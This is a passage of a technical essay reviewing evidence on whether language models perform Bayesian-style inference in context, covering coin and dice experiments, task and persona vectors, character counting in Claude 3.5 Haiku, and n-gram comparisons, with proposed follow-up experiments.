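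### Whether to call this Bayesian

In one sense, every language model is Bayesian. Multiplying its forecasts together gives a probability for every possible sequence, and each forecast is the conditional probability implied by those sequence probabilities. Calling a model Bayesian is therefore informative only if we specify the latent variables, such as a coin's fixed bias. Gupta and colleagues ask only whether the model's forecasts behave like those of a Bayesian predictor, not whether the model is explicitly one.

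Even then, a flexible prior can explain a lot after the fact, including any starting preference for heads and some forecasts that look overconfident. For example, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts often went too far towards zero or one. A prior that contains only very lopsided coins would also push forecasts too far towards the extremes. If every coin in the prior lands heads either 5 or 95 per cent of the time, 75 heads in 100 flips lead to a forecast of 0.95. The same prior would make forecasts for a fair coin swing between the extremes, so researchers can test this explanation on other coins.

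A discount can explain away even more, because it treats forgetting, which would be an error for a fixed coin, as a reasonable response to a coin that may change, like the dice the croupier swaps. A good fit with a freely chosen discount is therefore evidence that the model averages recent flips in an orderly way, but not that it performs Bayesian inference about a fixed coin. The fit would support that claim only if the discount stayed near one on sequences from a fixed coin, and most values fitted so far are well below one.

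Order effects on flips that the prompt describes as independent count against the claim, and no prior over fixed coins can explain them. The reply by Chlon and colleagues addresses how much worse the model's forecasts are, rather than whether the model makes this inference. Both sides can be right. The measured losses are small, so a Bayesian predictor is a useful approximation for long lists of symbols, but the evidence doesn't support calling the model's own procedure Bayesian.

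Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2020 and 2024, and no exact repeat of Gupta and colleagues' experiment on 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest is the study by Li and colleagues, whose nine models have between 8 and 397 billion weights and include Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026. They compared a list of flips with a summary of its counts, which is the same evidence for a Bayesian predictor. After either one, they added 16 new flips and measured how far the estimate still followed the old proportion of heads ($a$) and how far it followed the new one ($S$). The weight of the old evidence, in flips, is

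$$w=16\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

For 64 old flips, a Bayesian predictor with any Beta prior (the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet prior) has a weight of exactly 64, because the prior cancels in the ratio. The nine models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 for a list and from 9 to 151 for a summary, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Forgetting could explain the weights for lists, with discounts of about 0.967 to 0.995, but no discount below one could produce the weight of 151 for a summary.

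This is the strongest result against the Bayesian description, because neither of the usual adjustments can explain it. Even if it is reasonable for a model to trust a summary less than a full list, that would explain only weights below 64. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also concludes, from a broader set of tests, that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

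The models gave the flips close to the correct weight when they reasoned in writing first. Once a reasoning step had put the counts into the context, the models weighted 64 flips as if there were 58 to 67, whether the flips came as a list or a summary. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

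## What dice experiments can and cannot say about natural language

As the rolls accumulate, the hidden states of the three-dice model approach the task vector of the die being rolled. This result alone does not show that a chatbot identifies the subject of a conversation or the task in a prompt in the same way. Both models are transformers trained to predict the next token, but they differ in size, in training data and in what they have to predict.

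### What the inference requires

Results from dice experiments apply to natural language only if three conditions hold. First, text must have an unobserved quantity that, like the die, stays the same long enough for evidence about it to build up. Second, a short summary of the context must keep most of this evidence, as the six counts do for a die. Third, a model trained on text must learn to compute and use this summary in the same way as one trained on dice rolls, even though its weights also have to handle grammar, facts and much else. Coin-flip prompts give some reason to doubt the third condition, since pretrained models often gave the listed flips the wrong weight.

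Researchers also need to specify what "the same way" means. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. The parts may have the same function, lie at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect similarly to other parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or hidden states.

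Trott tested two of these, depth and stage of training, on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million weights and were trained on the same text. In all four sizes, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The training step alone explained 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' depth varied much more, especially between sizes. If depth varies this much among such similar models, a finding about the fourth layer of a dice model is a poor guide to where a language model does something similar, and claims about function are more likely to carry over.

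Some conclusions from dice experiments depend on few of these premises. The three-dice model shows that a transformer trained only to predict tokens can learn hidden states that follow a posterior. This refutes any general argument that next-token training can't produce such hidden states, and it holds whatever models trained on natural language do.

A dice result can also suggest a hypothesis to test on a real model. If tasks in a prompt are like dice, the hidden states for each familiar task should approach a point specific to that task as examples accumulate, and the hidden states for an unfamiliar task should stay away from those points. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) explains that such tests are difficult in practice because each attention head matters less on its own in larger models, and interpretable structure is harder to identify outside artificial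 tasks. Its own experiments use hundreds of small models trained on brackets and question formation, where researchers know the correct rule.

The claim that language models work like the dice model is much stronger. Supporting it requires all the premises, as well as interventions on the language model itself, because a different mechanism could produce the same pattern of hidden states.

### Word tasks in 12 pretrained models

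Yan and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 12 word tasks, such as translating English into French, giving the opposite of a word, or putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt contained 20 example pairs in the form "hot: cold", then a new word and a colon. They recorded the hidden state at that last colon, where the model has to produce the answer, and averaged it over 100 prompts to get a vector for each task.

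In new prompts, the space spanned by these vectors explained the most variation in a middle layer, between 41 and 71 per cent of the way through the model, where the share explained was between 0.51 and 0.70. For comparison, the researchers made up unnatural tasks, such as writing the input word twice or spelling the answer backwards. The share for these tasks was at most 0.12 in 11 of the 12 models.

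They also wrote each hidden state as a combination of five task vectors and checked whether the right task had the largest coefficient. The results followed the pattern that the dice experiments predict. After one worked pair, the right task had the largest coefficient in 18 to 32 per cent of cases, which is about chance. This rose to at least 97 per cent after four pairs, and after 20 it was 100 per cent in every model. In the unnatural tasks, no vector dominated, and the largest coefficient was only 0.37 to 0.51.

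Gemma-3-4B is the exception. The share explained was 0.70 for ordinary tasks, the highest of any model, but it was also 0.41 for unnatural tasks and 0.38 for plain prose with no task. The model's hidden states share a large component whatever the input, and this component overlaps with the space of the task vectors. Subtracting the prose figure leaves 0.32 for ordinary tasks and about 0.04 for unnatural ones, so some contrast remains. Gemma-3-4B is also the only multimodal model in the set, but Yan and colleagues don't explain why it differs.

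A clear task vector is not evidence that a model can perform the task. Llama 3 8B had the lowest median accuracy, 0.08, even though the task could be identified from its hidden states every time. Gemma-3-4B had the highest, 0.80. The scoring counts only the first token of an answer, which may explain part of Llama's low accuracy.

The result for unnatural tasks is also weaker than the result for dice. The researchers know that an unseen die was absent from training, but web text surely contains some repeated words and reversed spellings. Hidden states for these tasks might lie outside the space of the 12 task vectors only because the space was built without vectors for them. To test this, researchers could leave out an ordinary task, such as matching countries to capitals, and build the space from the other 11. If the country prompts then also fell outside it, the low share would show only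 that a task was missing from the list, not that the model had switched from retrieval to learning.

### Personas as dice

Yan and colleagues used a setting from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* as a closer analogue of repeated rolls. A prompt lists statements that one kind of person would make about themselves and ends with "Another statement about myself:". The persona corresponds to the die, and each statement to a roll. The researchers used the three most clearly separated of the five personas they measured: psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. They recorded the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the prompt and wrote it as a combination of three persona vectors, with coefficients that sum to one.

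For prompts made of psychopathy statements, the weight on the right persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95 over 128 statements. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the posterior probability calculated as if every statement were independent and as informative as the first appears to be.

| Statements in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
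| Share of variation explained by the persona vectors | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Posterior from equally informative statements | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method guarantees the starting weight of 1/3, because the three prompts are identical when they contain no statements. The later rise is real, but it is much slower than a posterior's. A weight of 0.40 after one statement implies odds of 4 to 3 over each rival, and 16 such statements would raise the odds to about 100 to 1, but the measured weight after 16 statements was 0.60. The jump between 64 and 128 statements may also be partly due to the method, because the researchers built the persona vectors from prompts with exactly 128 statements.

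One reply is that the statements are not independent. Many of them repeat the same idea in other words, so the tenth should count for less than the first. *Belief Dynamics* similarly models the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by assuming that the evidence from $N$ examples is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which grows more slowly than $N$ when $\alpha$ is positive. This fits Llama's behaviour on held-out data well. However, fitting $\alpha$ freely makes it easier for a Bayesian description to match the behaviour, just as fitting the discount freely does for coins.

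Yan and colleagues also mixed statements from two personas in prompts of 32. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985). They take this as a counterpart of the mixed posteriors in the dice model. But if one persona wrote all 32 statements, a split of 24 to 8 should leave little doubt about which one did. A hidden state that contained an average of the statements would produce a straight line. A heavily discounted posterior would also look nearly straight, so the results don't distinguish between the two.

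The depth of the effect raises the same question. It was clearest at the sixth of 32 layers in Llama, and after the very first layer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the weight reached 0.955. Yan and colleagues point out that one attention layer is enough to pool the statements, as it is for dice. But one layer could also simply record that the prompt contains many words about science. The persona data allow a direct test because they include statements that each persona would reject. A list of rejected science statements uses much the same vocabulary as a list of accepted ones but implies the opposite attitude, so a hidden state that tracks the persona should move away from the science vector.

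Yan and colleagues could not repeat all their dice tests on pretrained models, because the set of possible tokens is far too large. They also had no exact posterior to compare with the weights, because nobody knows a pretrained model's prior over personas. They describe their evidence from these models as observational and leave steering along the persona vectors to future work. *Belief Dynamics* steered activations in the same Llama model and found that this shifted the curve relating behaviour to the number of examples. This result makes it plausible that persona directions affect the output, but it doesn't test whether the weights act as probabilities.

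Researchers could run such a test without a known posterior. They would record the model's forecasts after 128 statements from each persona, overwrite the three weights with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and check whether the new forecast matches the average of the three recorded forecasts under those weights. This is the same intervention as on the dice model, with the model's own forecasts in place of the true dice.

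### Counting characters in a commercial model

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provides much better causal evidence for a count that a language model learned from ordinary text. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their company, Anthropic. Emails, code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to count the characters so far in the line, infer the maximum width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

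The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the hidden states after an early layer for each of 150 character counts, and six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages. Removing these directions raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line was 42 characters long. Replacing the component for 42 with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line, so the model uses this count.

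A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but the averages lie along a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a straight line would need a huge range to keep 150 values distinguishable, while a curve can separate neighbouring values at about the same distance from the origin. The curved shape also lets an attention head rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line width, so that the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full.

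The model's counting partly resembles the dice circuit. Several heads in the first layer attend only to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over the text. While a head attends to the break, it contributes a default estimate, which is that number of tokens times an average length of about four characters. After it switches, it contributes a larger estimate, corrected for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different points, so their sum tracks the character count. Like the start token in the dice circuit, the line break supplies information about quantity that an average of the tokens would lose. In Trott's terms, the function is similar but the arrangement differs. One head is enough for dice, whereas five heads in Haiku's first layer reach an $R^2$ of 0.93 and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

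The study also shows the risk of probing for quantities taken from a simple model. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a broader map of the computation, and made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the language model does not represent cleanly. They recommend studying tasks that come naturally to language models over tasks chosen for their theoretical interest.

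Line width could combine the advantages of both approaches, because it is a latent variable in realistic text whose posterior can be calculated. The Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, begins with a line of 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have made it 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, and the next word, "a", would have made it 42, which leaves only 40 or 41. If widths come in steps of five, as in the experiment, the width is 40. Haiku places line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line, which is about as early as this example allows. Gurnee and colleagues left open how closely the model follows these bounds, and whether it combines earlier lines by taking the longest or by averaging recent ones. An exact comparison with the posterior would test both Bayesian inference and its mechanism on the kind of text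 that occurs in training.

### Counts in the training data

Researchers can also compare forecasts with counts on whole texts. For *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. He compared its forecasts with those of rules based on N-grams, which are runs of N tokens. After "the tired dog", one rule's forecast is based on what followed these exact words in the training data. Another rule allows any word in place of "tired", and a third ignores that position altogether.

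There are 378 such rules that use up to seven tokens of context. For each of the model's forecasts, Nguyen picked the rule that came closest. That rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 78 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with a different measure of closeness. On Wikipedia the figure was 68 per cent. Forecasts that varied little between five training runs were easier to match.

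Much of this agreement depends on choosing the rule after seeing the model's forecast. A single rule, fixed in advance, agreed with the TinyStories model only 56.7 per cent of the time. That rule uses the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training data. Nguyen therefore says the rules describe the forecasts but do not explain them. For a die, however, one formula gives the whole forecast at every position.

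Nguyen counted tokens in the training data, while the dice models count them in the context. A language model needs both, and dice experiments don't test how it combines them. Researchers could add rules that use counts from the current document, choose a rule on one set of stories, and test it on another. Any gain in agreement with the model would be an estimate of how much of its behaviour resembles the count rule.

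### Where text and dice differ

No one can list the latents of English text. A page may be a biography, a school essay and the work of a particular author all at once, and each description implies a different posterior. The best way to address this is for researchers to plant a latent of their own. In the training data for a small language model, they could replace each "big" or "large" with one of the two words, chosen by flipping a coin that has a new bias for each document. Wherever one of these words comes next, the count rule gives the right probability of "big" relative to "large". Since the rest of the text would remain ordinary prose, the experiment would show whether the model still uses the mechanism from the coin experiments when it has much else to learn.

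Topics also shift, whereas a single die stays the same for the whole sequence. The croupier setup makes this difference less important, because its dice also change during a sequence and the optimal predictor can still be written down. To test whether a pretrained model assumes that a persona stays fixed, researchers could show it 64 statements from one persona followed by 64 from another. The model should end up giving the two personas roughly equal weight if it treats the persona as fixed, but should give the second most of the weight well before the end if it allows for change.

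A large vocabulary creates a more serious problem for the count rule. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and one of them has come up ten times in 1,000. Adding one imaginary observation of every token gives it a probability of 11/51,000, or about 0.0002, which is absurdly low. The remedy is a prior that reflects how common each token is. If $f_a$ is the usual frequency of token $a$ and $s$ is the number of imaginary observations, the forecast becomes

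$$P(x_{t+1}=a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\frac{n_a+s f_a}{t+s}.$$

With $s=1{,}000$ and a usual frequency of 0.0001, the same token gets a probability of about 0.005. The attention head that computes the count rule needs to change only at the start token, which must supply the usual frequencies and receive $s$ times the attention of a single roll. Fitting the counts into the hidden state is harder, because the vectors for so many tokens have to overlap. But most tokens never occur in a given context, so the model has far fewer counts to keep at once. Training models on dice with 6, 60, 600 and 6,000 faces of unequal frequency, while keeping hidden states at 128 numbers, would show how many faces it takes before the counts become inaccurate and what the models do instead.

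Many statistics matter at once in text, and a hidden state may have to hold all of them. The line-break study gives some evidence that a model can keep them separate, because Haiku represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, but those are only two quantities. To test more, researchers could plant several independent coins in the same documents, one for each pair of synonyms, and overwrite the model's estimate for one of them. If the forecasts for the other pairs changed too, the model would not be keeping the estimates separate. Adding pairs would show how many estimates fit before they interfere.

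Some structure, such as the small pool of bracket strings, has no short summary. Text contains names, promises and plot details that may become relevant at any time, and a summary of the topic won't preserve them. However, a transformer can attend to earlier tokens again, so it doesn't need to compress everything into one vector. It could keep a good summary of the topic and still look up details. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could take two documents on the same topic by the same author, swap their first halves, and record how much the model's predictions change. For a known die, the change should be close to zero after many rolls. In text, it would probably be small for common words and large for names.

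Even if these differences were harmless, dice models and language models might still develop different mechanisms because of their size and training. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) studies how well interpretability tools transfer between language models, using 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion weights. It attributes a transferred tool's errors to parts of the models that were not covered by the data used to connect them. If so, dice rolls would be poor data for connecting a dice model to a language model, since they would leave nearly everything in the language model uncovered. The paper also cites a finding by Usama and Chang that when several models share information, researchers can decode it from each of them even if it has little influence on their predictions. Matching probe results in a dice model and a language model would therefore be weak evidence of a shared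 mechanism.

Changing a language model's training data gives a more convincing test. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) inserted synthetic sequences into the training of four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, while induction heads were forming. The heads formed faster at every size. Sequences identified with the smallest model worked better on the largest model than sequences identified with the largest model itself. A similar experiment could vary the number of authors in a small language model's training text while keeping the amount of text fixed. If the dice results carry over, models trained on few authors should treat a new author as a mixture of familiar ones, and models trained on many should estimate the new author's habits from the context.

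### Geometry that depends on the kind of context

There may also be no single mechanism for dice results to carry over to. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, compared several kinds of context in Gemma-2-27B. They treated the hidden states at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends. If $v_k=h_{k+1}-h_k$ is the step from one hidden state to the next, the angle at that point is

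$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}.$$

A smaller angle means a straighter path. In ordinary prose, the path became straighter towards the middle layers, and this effect was weaker when the researchers shuffled the words. They then assigned 36 words to the squares of a six-by-six grid and gave the model a random walk over the grid. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the path straightened and the model gave higher scores to words on neighbouring squares. The two changes correlated at 0.99 across the five lengths tested.

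Results differed for prompts with worked examples. In a task that matches countries to capitals, more examples straightened the path through the fixed text that introduces each answer, but not through the answer itself. In riddles, the path through the answer bent more after eight examples than at first. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that language models use different strategies depending on the task's structure, and warn against generalising from one kind of task.

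Yan and colleagues found task vectors in word tasks, including a version of the country task, that were similar to those found with dice. Resemblance alone would suggest that findings from dice might carry over to persona lists and fail for word tasks, because lists of rolls are much more like the grid walks than like questions and answers. The task vector finding is compatible with the straightness results of Hosseini and colleagues, because straightness is measured between neighbouring tokens within one prompt, while task vectors are found by comparing the same position across prompts. A path can therefore move towards a task vector without becoming straighter. The straightness results are also correlations within one model family, so a change in straightness need not reflect a change in the underlying computation.

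The persona experiments suggest that format matters to some extent. When Yan and colleagues replaced the list of statements with questions and yes-or-no answers about five personas, the weight on the right persona in Llama levelled off at about 0.7. They suggest that "no" is weak evidence because it rules out only one persona in five. But four such answers about different personas would leave only one, and the prompts contained up to 128 answers. As examples accumulated, the weight closely followed the model's own answers (correlation 0.92), although both would rise with the number of examples anyway.

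Researchers could separate format from mechanism by using persona vectors from the list format to steer answers in the question format. If these vectors worked as well as ones taken from the question format, the two formats would probably share a representation of the persona. As a control, researchers could train a dice model on plain lists of rolls and on question-and-answer versions from the same dice, then measure straightness and task vectors in each format. Since the correct forecast is the same in both formats, any difference in geometry would have to come from the format.
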